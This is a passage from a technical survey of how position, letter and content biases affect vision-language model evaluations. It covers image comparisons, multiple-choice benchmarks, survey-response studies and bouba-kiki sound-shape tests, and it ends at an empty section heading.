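Some comparisons with human judgement do not reverse the order of the images. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with ten photographs that had a very wide range of brightness and used seven methods to fit each one to an ordinary display. Twenty observers in a dark room had compared the resulting images for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. Six VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then made the same comparisons.

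The instructions called the first image "A" and the second "B", so each letter always went with the same position. Seven versions of each photograph make 21 pairs, and each of the 6 models judged every pair three times. For 10 photographs, that gives the 3,780 assessments that the paper reports (21 × 10 × 6 × 3). The total therefore doesn't include a second set of queries with the images in reverse order, and the paper doesn't describe one.

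Repeating a question measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. Claude changed its answer on 1–2% of pairs, depending on the attribute, and InternVL-3.5 on 13–18%. But a model that always chose "A" would never change its answer, so high repeatability does not rule out even strong position bias. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the order changed and on 10.5% when the same question was repeated.

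Mehmood and colleagues found that repeatability is a poor guide to agreement with people. They turned each model's choices into a ranking of the seven methods and compared it with the human ranking. Claude's answers were almost equally repeatable on both colourfulness and contrast, but its rank correlation with people was 0.93 for colourfulness and only 0.54 for contrast. GPT-5.2 was less repeatable but had the highest correlation for overall preference, 0.86. These figures are imprecise because there were only seven methods to rank, and even a correlation of 0.75 narrowly missed statistical significance.

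The effect of a slot preference on such a ranking depends on how the test orders the images in each pair. Suppose the seven versions are in a fixed list and the one higher in the list always comes first. A model that always picks the first image will then choose the top version in all six of its comparisons, the next version in five, and so on. Its ranking will copy the list, so it will have the same correlation with the human ranking as the list does, which could be positive or negative. If the order within each pair is random, the same preference mostly adds noise and makes the model's ranking less like the human one.

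The results contain some evidence that the models' choices depended on the images. GPT-5.2 and Gemini chose different images on 10% of pairs for contrast and 29% for colourfulness, even though each model answered both questions about a pair in the same reply. Two models that chose by slot alone would disagree equally often on both questions. Grok-4.1 and InternVL-3.5 disagreed on 65% of pairs for overall quality, more than the 50% expected by chance. This could reflect opposite preferences for images or for slots, and only reversing the order of the images in each pair could distinguish the two.

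### Similarity judgements and comparisons without a slot

Tests of visual similarity use the same format but add a reference picture and ask which of the two images is more like it. *VLIC* (2025), which trained an image-compression system on the preferences of VLMs, concludes that these models can replicate human similarity judgements when prompted to reason about the differences. However, in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest VLMs often disagreed with people. They asked about one aspect of similarity at a time, because two images can be alike in colour but not in pose.

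The paper's main dataset has about a million human votes on which of three images is the odd one out. In a second dataset, people chose which of two outputs from image-processing or 3D software is closer to a reference, for example in texture or lighting. Five people voted on each question. Agreement is the probability that a randomly chosen voter picked the same image as the model. For comparison, the paper reports human consensus, the probability that two random voters agree with each other. If four people choose one image and one person chooses the other, consensus is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that picks the majority's choice scores 0.80. A model can therefore exceed human consensus, which is best understood as how well one typical person predicts another.

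Wang and colleagues tested ordinary VLMs in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the reference between two candidates and answered "left" or "right". They averaged the results over both orders, or over all six arrangements of the three images for the odd-one-out task. In the rating version, the model scored the similarity of each pair of images from 0 to 10, again in both orders, and the candidate with the higher score counted as its choice. Position bias has less effect on ratings because each candidate appears in the same position beside the reference.

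For the open models, the averaging used the probabilities of the two answers, which keeps more information than averaging the answers themselves. Suppose a model gives the left slot a probability of 0.9 when image X is there and 0.6 when image Y is there. It answers "left" both times, so counting only its answers gives a tie. But X received 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so it wins with an average of 0.65. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only text, so when they chose different images in the two orders, the result was an even split. The published figures are averages and do not show how often this happened.

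On the reference task, GPT-5.4 agreed with voters 77.9% of the time when it chose directly and 73.7% when it gave ratings. Human consensus was about 89%. Some open models did far worse with ratings. On pictures of a scene rendered from a new camera position, InternVL3.5-14B agreed with people 86.5% of the time when it chose directly and 23.6% when it gave ratings. Position bias cannot explain the 23.6%, because averaging over both orders pulls a model that favours one position towards 50%. The way the model assigned ratings must have systematically favoured the output that people rejected.

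Comparing embeddings avoids answer slots altogether. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an image, here together with a short text naming the aspect of interest. The evaluator measures how alike two embeddings u and v are by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. If the reference is (3, 4), candidate X is (4, 3) and candidate Y is (5, 0), the similarity to the reference is 24/25 = 0.96 for X and 15/25 = 0.60 for Y, and X is the choice.

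The model processes each image separately, with the same instruction and no indication that it is part of a choice. The images therefore have no order and no letter or word labels. The formula also gives the same value for cos(u, v) and cos(v, u). Listing Y before X therefore changes nothing, and the flip rate is zero by construction. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not average over orders for embeddings.

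A flip rate of zero is not evidence of human-like judgement here, since embeddings that captured nothing relevant would have it too. The best unmodified embedding model, SteerViT, agreed with voters 74.0% of the time on the reference task, close to the agreement rate for GPT-5.4's ratings and below the rate for its direct choices. Embeddings can also be biased by image content. When the researchers used their own embedding model, trained on the human votes, to compare images by the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. An embedding score also measures only one way of using a model, so an evaluator cannot infer from it what a chatbot from the same family will answer when a user shows it two pictures and asks which is better.

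A model that processes the images separately cannot compare them in detail. Wang and colleagues also built a version that processes both images together without giving them an order. VLMs normally attach a later position code to the second image. This version gives both images the same codes, lets each draw on the other in the same way, and uses two identical readout units to summarise one image each. Swapping the images only swaps the two summaries, so their cosine similarity stays the same. After training on the human votes, this version agreed with people on 79.3% of the reference questions, compared with 77.9% for the version with separate embeddings.

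## Separating letters from positions: species questions and surveys

Like the image comparisons above, most multiple-choice tests keep each label in one place. If A is always at the top, an evaluator who shuffles the answers still cannot tell whether a model prefers the letter A or the top line. To separate the two, the evaluator has to print the letters in a different order or remove them.

### Shuffling the letters and removing them

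*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early study of text-only models, uses both methods. One of its tests used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. Llama-30B answered 53.1% correctly in the original arrangement, 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D. With the correct answers at A, it beat gpt-3.5-turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original arrangement.

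Zheng and colleagues measured this habit using recall, the accuracy by slot described earlier, calculated for each of the four letters. Counting how often a model answers "A" is a poor measure because the count also depends on how often A is correct. The standard deviation of the four recalls measures how uneven they are, and it is zero for a model that does equally well wherever the answer sits. For llama-30B, moving the correct answers to A, B, C and D in turn gave accuracies of 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2%, which have a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

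In the first manipulation, the option letters were in random order, such as B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared in every position, so a preference for the top line no longer made recall differ between letters. In the second, the options had no letters, and the model answered with the text of the option it chose. The table gives the results for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

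| | Unevenness, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Unevenness, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

The unevenness remained after the shuffling and almost disappeared when the letters were removed, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for letters was the main cause. The shuffling is good evidence for this model. Removing the letters is weaker evidence, because it also changes how a model answers. For the open models, the evaluators calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as the answer. This method doesn't require the model to indicate a line, so a tendency to indicate the top line could also disappear when the letters are removed.

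Removing the letters did not always reduce unevenness much. On MMLU, it fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for llama-30B and rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for llama-2-13B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter and position preferences may partly cancel each other out in some models. They advise against removing letters as a remedy because it usually made the models less accurate.

### Birds, aircraft and reversed lists

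*Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* extended the study of selection bias to VLMs. Each item shows a photograph, such as one of a yellow-headed blackbird, and asks which of four descriptions matches it. The photographs come from six collections covering birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and about 10,000 species of plants and animals. Answers are scored against facts rather than majority opinion, so the scores measure accuracy, but a preference for a letter distorts them just as it distorts agreement with people.

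The difficulty of an item depends on its wrong descriptions. For a question about a bird, the wrong descriptions on easy items come from unrelated categories, such as vehicles or food. On medium items they describe other birds, and on hard items they describe the birds most like the right one. The researchers chose them by using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable embeddings, to measure how similar the descriptions were. For birds, the average cosine similarity between right and wrong descriptions was 0.22 on easy items, 0.43 on medium items and 0.85 on hard ones. Each item has one version that names the species in the options and one that doesn't. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters.

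The models saw each list from A down to D and again from D down to A. A model that likes the letter A picks A too often in both formats. A model that likes the top line picks A too often in the first format and D in the second. The paper shows how three models distributed their answers on the bird items without names:

- **LLaVA-v1.5-13B** had no clear favourite on easy items. On hard ones it chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct, whether A stood at the top or the bottom. This is a preference for the letter.
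- **InternVL2.5-8B** stayed close to the true distribution, with a moderate lean towards A on hard items in both formats.
- **Qwen2.5-VL-3B** leaned slightly towards A on easy items, even when A came last. On hard items it chose D too often when D came first. The paper gives two accounts of its favourite in the ordinary list: the figure captions name A, which would make this a position bias, but the main text names C, which would not.

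The bias grew with difficulty, which fits the bonus account better than the coin-toss account. LLaVA got every easy bird item right in the ordinary format. If it ignored the content of a fixed share of questions, it should have missed some of these.

The same paper reports accuracy in both formats. These are the figures for birds without names, with the reversed list in brackets.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
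|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 (100) | 99.4 (99.0) | 64.9 (63.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100 (92.6) | 99.1 (88.6) | 61.8 (46.4) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100 (100) | 98.7 (99.1) | 62.2 (61.0) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 100 (94.7) | 91.8 (82.8) | 37.5 (34.7) |

On hard items LLaVA's accuracy differs by less than three points between the formats, although its preference for A is enormous in both.

The preference for A may also hide some real ability. LLaVA answered A on about 75% of hard items. If the preference took over at random, LLaVA would have ignored the content of two thirds of the items. Its 37.5% accuracy would then imply about 62% on the remaining third, as good as InternVL. If the preference works more like a bonus added to A's score on every item, 62% overstates what LLaVA could do on the other items.

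Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell by 7 to 55 points when the list was reversed, across all 36 combinations of collection, difficulty and naming. On medium aircraft items with names, it dropped from 98.0% to 43.1%. Because the correct answers were evenly spread, a letter or position preference of constant strength would barely change the average. Either the reversed list made the model's preferences much stronger, or the model matched letters to the wrong descriptions. Zheng and colleagues had warned that shuffled letters make a question less natural, and gpt-3.5-turbo lost three to four points in their test. Unusual lettering therefore separates the two biases but may cause errors that an ordinary list would not.

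Changing the symbols did not remove the preference either. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, LLaVA favoured "1" in both the ordinary and the reversed list, and its accuracy on hard birds without names fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. It therefore seems to favour the first member of a familiar series rather than the character "A". Labels that belong to no series, such as the opaque codes and invented words in later sections, avoid that cue.

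### Estimating the habit and subtracting it

If a model's bias is roughly the same on every question, an evaluator can measure it and remove it from the model's scores. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One is cyclic permutation, in which the model answers each four-option question four times, with the contents rotated so that every option appears once under each letter. The evaluator then averages the probabilities the model gave to each option.

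Their cheaper method, PriDe, assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option under that letter).

The prior is the model's tendency to choose a letter in its usual place, and the belief is its assessment of the option's content. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum. Over a full rotation, each letter is paired with every option once, so the beliefs add the same total to each letter, and any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior. The evaluator estimates the prior from rotations of a few questions and divides it out of the answer probabilities for the others.

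Suppose a model choosing between two options, X and Y, gives A a probability of 0.8 when A is X and 0.6 when A is Y. It answers "A" both times, so it chooses X in one order and Y in the other. The odds in favour of A are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their geometric mean, 2.45, is the prior for A. Dividing each of the odds by this prior gives odds of 1.63 to 1 for X in both orders, or a probability of 62%. The method needs the model's probabilities, or many repeated answers to estimate them.

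On ARC, cyclic permutation reduced the unevenness of recall by 8.6 points on average across 20 models and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. PriDe, with 5% of the questions rotated, reduced the unevenness by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, using only 15% more queries than a single pass. Neither method separates the effect of letters from that of positions, since both correct for the combined effect.

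The VLM benchmark proposes a related correction. It averages the model's answer probabilities over questions with no meaningful content, and again over a random 10% of the real ones. It shifts each average so that its four values sum to zero, and the mean of the two is the bias vector B. For each question it then changes the model's four raw scores, or logits, L:

L′ = L − sB, with s = 1 / (1 + exp(c − 2)).

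Here c is the gap between the highest logit and the mean, a rough measure of confidence, so the correction is weaker when the model is more confident. The method relies on a balanced answer key. If A were correct on 70% of the sampled questions, part of the average would come from the model answering correctly, and the correction would penalise that.

With these default settings, the correction is also small. Suppose both averages give A 75% and the other letters 8.3% each. B then differs by 0.67 between A and the other letters, and s cannot exceed 0.88, so the correction lowers A by at most 0.59 logits relative to the others. That changes an "A" answer only if its probability was less than 1.8 times the runner-up's. Dividing by a prior with the same values, as PriDe would, changes an "A" answer whose probability was up to nine times the runner-up's.

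The benchmark reports the correction's effect as accuracy in the ordinary format. LLaVA gained 8.5 points on average on medium items and 3.1 on hard ones. Its largest gain was on medium dogs with names, from 45.0% to 66.3%, where A's lead over the other letters must often have been small. On hard birds without names, where its preference for A was very strong, it gained 1.1 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the change ranged from −0.7 to +1.8 points, and some of these changes involve very few items. A gain of 0.57 points on the 350 aircraft photographs, for example, is two photographs. Accuracy alone does not show how much of LLaVA's preference for A remained after the correction. Recall by letter, or the share of items answered the same way in both formats, would have measured that directly.

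### All four combinations of order and letter

*StylisticBias* applied the four arrangements described earlier to social judgements of generated faces, such as whether a person looks wealthy or poor. The percentages below are invented to illustrate what comparing the four arrangements can show.

| Options as printed | Chooses "wealthy" | Chooses (a) | Chooses the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) wealthy, (b) poor | 90% | 90% | 90% |
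| (b) poor, (a) wealthy | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| (a) poor, (b) wealthy | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| (b) wealthy, (a) poor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Each average isolates one preference, because the other two cancel. This model favours "wealthy" by 10 points, the letter (a) by 20 and the first line by 10. The ordinary swap, which uses only the first and third versions, would give the same 60% for "wealthy" but one combined figure of 80% for the letter (a) and the first line.

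In *StylisticBias*, each of six open VLMs answered every question in all four versions with three random seeds. The score for a face and word pair is the share of favourable answers among the 12 replies. The 60% in the example could still come from a bias towards the word "wealthy", whatever the face. *StylisticBias* therefore changes one feature of the face, such as the clothing, and subtracts the original face's score from the new one, which cancels any constant bias towards a word. On average, the changes in appearance moved the score for "stylish" by 0.244 and for "wealthy" by 0.114, while the scores for "honest" and "loyal" hardly moved.

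A shift of zero is harder to interpret. A model that always answers "(a)" scores 0.5 for every face, and one that always answers "honest" scores 1, so neither shows any shift. Qwen3-VL showed almost no shift in 80% of cases. It may have treated the change of appearance as irrelevant, or a habit of choosing one letter or word may have hidden a change in its judgement.

*SDGBiasBench* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a preference for content that persisted both when the options were reordered and when they were relabelled. The benchmark asks VLMs to estimate conditions in a region, such as access to electricity, from satellite pictures and other data. The three options describe low, middle and high development. In one test, InstructBLIP-7B received the questions without pictures or data, so it could only guess.

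| Format | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 56.2% | 20.5% | 23.3% |
| Reversed order | 52.8% | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| Random order | 57.4% | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| a, b, c | 53.9% | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 58.6% | 18.9% | 22.5% |

Reversing the order of the answers lowered the share of "high" by 3.4 points. If the model had simply preferred one end of the list, the shares of "high" and "low" would have swapped. Its preference therefore comes from the content of the answers, like the preference for the word "calm" described earlier.

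This result covers one model, and Lin and colleagues do not explain why it conflicts with their claim elsewhere in the paper that the same model favours the middle option. They also treat an even three-way split as the unbiased response when a question comes without evidence. That is debatable because the correct answers are not evenly distributed. Option B is correct for 43% of the health questions, for example, so a sensible guesser would not choose all three options equally often.

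### A survey in which the letter A decides

Letter and position biases can also make a model appear to resemble particular groups of people. The clearest example comes from text-only models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and compared the resulting distribution with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

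With the options in their original order, the models' answers depended more on the model than on the question. Small models put most of their probability on A regardless of the question. If the two options in the question about a person's sex had been reversed, the population GPT-2 seemed to represent would have switched from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders where there were too many. They measured the spread of the averaged answers with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain. A 95-to-5 split on a yes/no question gives 0.29. The entropy of human answers varied widely between questions. For example, the population is almost evenly split by sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they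 gave birth in the past year. For models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Entropy varied more for instruction-tuned models, but their answers were not generally closer to the human answers. GPT-4 was the closest to the census, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

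An even split has a peculiar effect on measured similarity. The study used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the model's distribution P equals the group's distribution Q and grows as they differ. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on a yes/no question. Its divergence is 0.005 from a group that splits 55–45 and 0.51 from a group that splits 90–10. The model appears to represent the first group far better, though it has expressed no view at all.

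Across the census data and several opinion surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the more a model seemed to resemble that group. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported that models without instruction tuning best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that models reflected widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the same opinion surveys, the best-matched groups had the most even answers within their categories, and widowed people and those over 65 had the least even. The apparent resemblance may therefore have come from how evenly the groups' answers were spread rather than from shared opinions.

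Averaging over answer orders hides a model's real preferences when its habit of choosing A overrides them, so an even average does not prove that the model has no opinion. For the small models, the evenness results largely from the averaging itself. It is more informative for larger models with a weaker preference for A. In both cases, however, the similarity scores favour groups with even answers, so they cannot show whose views a model shares.

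The main experiment changed only the order of the contents and always printed A first, so its "A-bias" combines letter bias and position bias. Another experiment, with several families of open models, randomised both letter and position. Letter bias was more common than position bias and declined less as models got larger. When the letter I replaced B, small models came to prefer "I", which supports the study's suggestion that they favour characters that often begin English sentences. With letters of more similar frequency, such as R, S and N, letter bias weakened somewhat but position bias became much stronger. Removing one arbitrary cue may thus make a model rely more on another, so an evaluator who chooses neutral labels still has to vary the order.

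### Right in every order

Some tests are stricter and count an answer as correct only if the model gives it in every order of the options. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this with text models and VLMs in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*. On A-OKVQA, a set of four-option questions about photographs, LLaVA-v1.5-13B answered 83.3% of the questions correctly in the original order and 47.3% correctly in all 24 orders. The older LLaVA-7B fell from 52.9% to 0.09%, or one question out of 1,145.

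Zong and colleagues compare these scores with 25%, the chance of guessing correctly once among four options, and report that more than half of the VLM results fell below it. But the chance of guessing correctly every time is much lower.

| Options | Orders | Guessing afresh in each order | Always the same letter or place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.14% | 0% |
| 4 | 24 | about 1 in 280 trillion | 0% |

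A score of 20% on four-option questions is therefore well above chance, because the model answered a fifth of the questions correctly in every arrangement, which guessing would almost never achieve. The same applies to milder versions of the test. Llama2-7B scored 27.3% on MMLU when it had to be right in four rotations of the options. Guessing would score 25% with a single arrangement, but only 0.4% when all four rotations must be right.

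The strict score is still useful alongside the ordinary one. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Llama2-7B answered 61.8% of questions correctly in the original order but only 8.2% correctly in both orders. The accuracies in the two orders can sum to at most 100% plus the share of questions answered correctly in both, which here is 108.2%, so accuracy in the reversed order was at most 46.4%. Reversing the options therefore lowered accuracy by at least 15 points.

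A model with a low strict score can still have the information it needs. Llama2-70B answered 64.7% of the MMLU questions correctly in the original order and 33.2% correctly in every order, but taking its most frequent answer across the orders gave 65.4%. This method recovered less for weaker models. Llama2-7B reached 33.6%, compared with 40.9% in the original order.

Zong and colleagues argue that position bias cannot explain their results, because a model's accuracy is much higher when the correct answer is always in its least favoured slot than when the model must answer correctly in every order. For Llama2-7B, the figures were 30.7% and 6.2%. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because even a pure position bias would produce a lower score on the stricter test. With the correct answer in the least favoured slot, the most tempting wrong answer is in the most favoured slot in only a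 third of the arrangements, but the stricter test includes all of them.

Their trial of PriDe is better evidence. If a model's bias toward a letter or position were the same on every question, dividing it out should have made the model's answers agree across orders. For Llama2-13B, the correction raised the strict score only from 18.3% to 19.3%. Much of the effect of order seems to have varied by question, and a single correction for the whole test cannot remove that variation.

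## Matching invented words to shapes: the bouba-kiki test

The bouba-kiki test uses two invented words and two shapes, one round and one spiky. Most people call the round shape "bouba" and the spiky one "kiki". Because the test includes both shapes, it can reveal whether a model prefers one word regardless of the picture. A model that always answers "bouba" agrees with most people on the round shape and disagrees on the spiky one, so its score depends on how the evaluator combines the two answers.

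### The human effect

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described the effect in 1929, using different invented words. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, cite a figure of 95% for people who see both shapes and hear both names at once. They note that this version of the test may exaggerate the effect, because it invites people to match one obvious contrast with another.

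Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, tested 917 speakers of 25 languages on a harder version. Participants saw both shapes, heard one word at a time and chose the shape that fitted it. Only those who matched both words as expected counted as congruent. The estimated share across languages was 72% (95% credible interval 56% to 82%). The raw shares ranged from 36% of Romanian speakers to 100% of Swedish speakers, and the share was reliably above 50% in 17 languages. In Romanian, "bouba" resembles *bubă*, a word for a wound that adults use with small children, and the association with sharp pain may have outweighed the effect of the sound.

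In their first answers, participants reliably matched "bouba" with the round shape in 22 languages, but "kiki" with the spiky shape in only 11. Ćwiek and colleagues suggest that "bouba" contains more sounds that evoke its shape than "kiki" does. They also note that people tend to like curved shapes. Such a preference would raise the score for "bouba" and lower the score for "kiki" even if the words had no influence.

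### What the both-correct rule rewards

Suppose a model sees one shape at a time and has to name it. It says "bouba" to the round shape with probability r and to the spiky shape with probability s. If the two answers are independent, the probability that both are right is

both correct = r(1 − s).

The table applies this to several imaginary respondents. The fourth row is the exception, because there the second answer depends on the first.

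| Respondent | Round shape right | Spiky shape right | Overall | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "bouba" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Says "bouba" at random 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Tosses a fair coin for each shape | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tosses once, then uses the other word | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Says "bouba" to all round and 75% of spiky shapes | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |

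Testing only round shapes would give the first respondent a perfect score, but the both-correct rule gives it zero. A respondent that ignores the shape and answers each question independently has r = s, so its both-correct score is r(1 − r), which is at most 25%. A preference for one word therefore cannot produce false agreement.

Someone who guesses on the first word may deliberately choose the other shape for the second, as in the fourth row, so people's two answers may not be independent. Ćwiek and colleagues therefore compared their 72% with a baseline of 50%, although independent guessing would give 25%. Most tests of models ask each question separately, so the model cannot take its previous answer into account, and 25% is the appropriate baseline.

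The rule can miss an effect of shape, as the last row shows. That respondent says "bouba" more often for round shapes than for spiky ones, but it scores 25%, the same as a coin toss. Only the separate rates for round and spiky shapes distinguish the two.

### Associations measured without a choice

The strongest evidence for the effect in VLMs comes from a method in which the model never has to pick an answer. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and an open-source version of CLIP, the embedding model described earlier. They invented 648 three-syllable words. Half were "sharp-type" words such as "kitaki", made of letters that people associate with sharpness, and half were "round-type" words such as "bodubo", made of letters associated with roundness.

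To measure how sharp a word seemed to the model, they took CLIP's embeddings of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and ten such as "plump", scaled each to length 1, and subtracted one group from the other:

w = Σ v(sharp adjectives) − Σ v(round adjectives).

The result, w, is a direction from round to sharp. A word's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and w. To get the embedding, Alper and Averbuch-Elor put each invented word in a phrase such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object". For CLIP, they embedded the phrase itself. For Stable Diffusion, they generated several images from the phrase and averaged the embeddings of those images.

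They summarised the scores with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sharp-type word scores higher than a randomly chosen round-type word. The AUC was 0.77 for CLIP and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion, where chance is 0.5. A direction built from the invented words instead separated the real adjectives almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 for CLIP and 0.97 for Stable Diffusion. A general lean towards "round" cannot explain these results, because it would shift every score by the same amount and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

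People could also match the generated images to invented words with some success. One hundred participants matched images to "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73% of the time. For other pairs of invented words, 75 participants were correct 55% of the time, much closer to chance.

It is less clear what the method measures. The CLIP test compares text with text, so CLIP could pass it without linking any word to a visible shape. English words for round and spiky things differ in their typical letters, and a model can learn this difference from text alone. Stable Diffusion produces pictures, but it uses a CLIP model to encode its prompts, so its spiky images may start from the same association between words. Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open whether the models memorised links between letters and shapes or learned something about the sounds the letters represent.

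A Japanese replication supports the vocabulary explanation. Iida and Funakura (2024), in *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, applied the same method to Japanese versions of both models and found AUCs of 0.43 for CLIP and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion. Japanese speakers show the effect clearly, so a general link between sound and shape should have appeared here too. Instead, the letter p came out as round and g as sharp, which fits Japanese words such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby") and *giza-giza* ("serrated"). However, Alper and Averbuch-Elor report positive results for a multilingual image generator in four languages besides English.

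### Choosing a word for a shape

Verhoef and colleagues gave four models (CLIP, ViLT, BLIP2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o) a test closer to the human one. They showed the models 17 pairs of shapes, most of them line drawings, and asked which invented syllable or word fitted each shape. Round-type syllables, such as "loo", combined m, n or l with a rounded vowel. Sharp-type syllables, such as "kee", combined t, k or p with an unrounded vowel.

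When the models picked a single syllable, CLIP and GPT-4o showed the expected pattern. For CLIP, the odds of choosing m, n or l were about a sixth as high for jagged shapes as for curved ones. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few shapes, and its 95% interval only just excludes an odds ratio of 1 (no difference). ViLT showed no clear preference, and BLIP2 mostly ignored the shape.

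The models clearly favoured certain words when they had to produce two syllables. BLIP2 chose only sharp-type words, whatever the picture. GPT-4o answered "nohmoh", a round-type word, in 25 of 33 trials, 13 times for curved shapes and 12 times for jagged ones. (Its safety system had rejected one jagged image.) It was therefore right on at least 13 of the 17 curved shapes (76%) but wrong on at least 12 of the 16 jagged ones, so it matched both shapes correctly in at most 4 of 16 pairs (25%).

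A model's preference for one word can also hide a real association. For example, a model might call both shapes "bouba" but give the word a probability of 80% for the round one and 70% for the spiky one. Verhoef and colleagues looked for such differences and found that CLIP gave "bouba" a high probability for both kinds of shape. Across the syllables, CLIP's probabilities moved slightly in the expected direction, but not significantly. They also asked GPT-4o to name each shape twice, once using only round-type syllables and once using only sharp-type ones. This kept "nohmoh" from competing with the sharp-type words, but the shape still had no significant effect on the probabilities.

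Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) followed up with a larger test of two CLIP versions in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*. One version processes images with a ResNet, an older type of network that builds larger features from small neighbouring regions. The other uses a Vision Transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The shapes again formed 17 pairs. For eight of these pairs, the researchers joined the same random points with curves in one shape and straight lines in the other, so the two shapes differed only in their edges.

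CLIP does not write answers, so the label it gave the highest probability for an image counted as its choice. The invented labels were of three kinds: the classic words (bouba, kiki, maluma and takete), two-syllable words like those in the 2024 study, and three-syllable words made with Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method. Each label appeared in ten prompts, five using it as a noun ("This is a …") and five as an adjective ("This drawing is …"). A pair of shapes counted as correct only if the round shape received a round-type label and the jagged shape received a sharp-type label.

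The test also included real English adjectives such as "curved" and "sharp" as a baseline. With these, both CLIP versions matched roughly 80% of pairs correctly. CLIP can therefore tell such drawings apart and connect them to text, so a failure on invented words would need another explanation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues remark that 80% is rather low for such clear differences.

With invented words, the results were mostly at chance. A few combinations did better, such as the ViT version with two-syllable words in the prompt "This drawing is …". But there were 60 combinations of model version, prompt and word source, so a few could have scored above chance by luck. The results evidently depend on the prompt, so a study with a single prompt could have reported a small effect or none.

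Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the models mostly chose the same few labels regardless of the image. They support this with the number of different labels chosen, divided by the number available. A low ratio alone cannot show that the choices ignored the shape, because a model that called every round shape "round" and every jagged one "jagged" would be right every time while using only 2 of 20 adjectives. The ratio was lowest for the real adjectives, at 0.28 for the ResNet version and 0.33 for the ViT version, and both versions did well on those adjectives.

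A collapse onto one type of label also does not fully explain the chance-level scores. A model that gave every shape the same type of label would score 0% under the both-correct rule, not 25%. Scores near 25% mean that the two shapes in a pair often received different types of label. The choices may have varied for reasons unrelated to roundness, as in the third row of the table above, or the shape may have had some influence that a bias towards one label partly hid, as in the last row. Separate results for round and jagged shapes would help distinguish these explanations.

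The adjective baseline shows that the models can distinguish the shapes and match them to real adjectives. A model may still be biased towards one invented word, even if it has no such bias among real adjectives. Real adjectives are also familiar units, while CLIP may split an unfamiliar word into pieces that have their own associations.

### Which shape receives more attention

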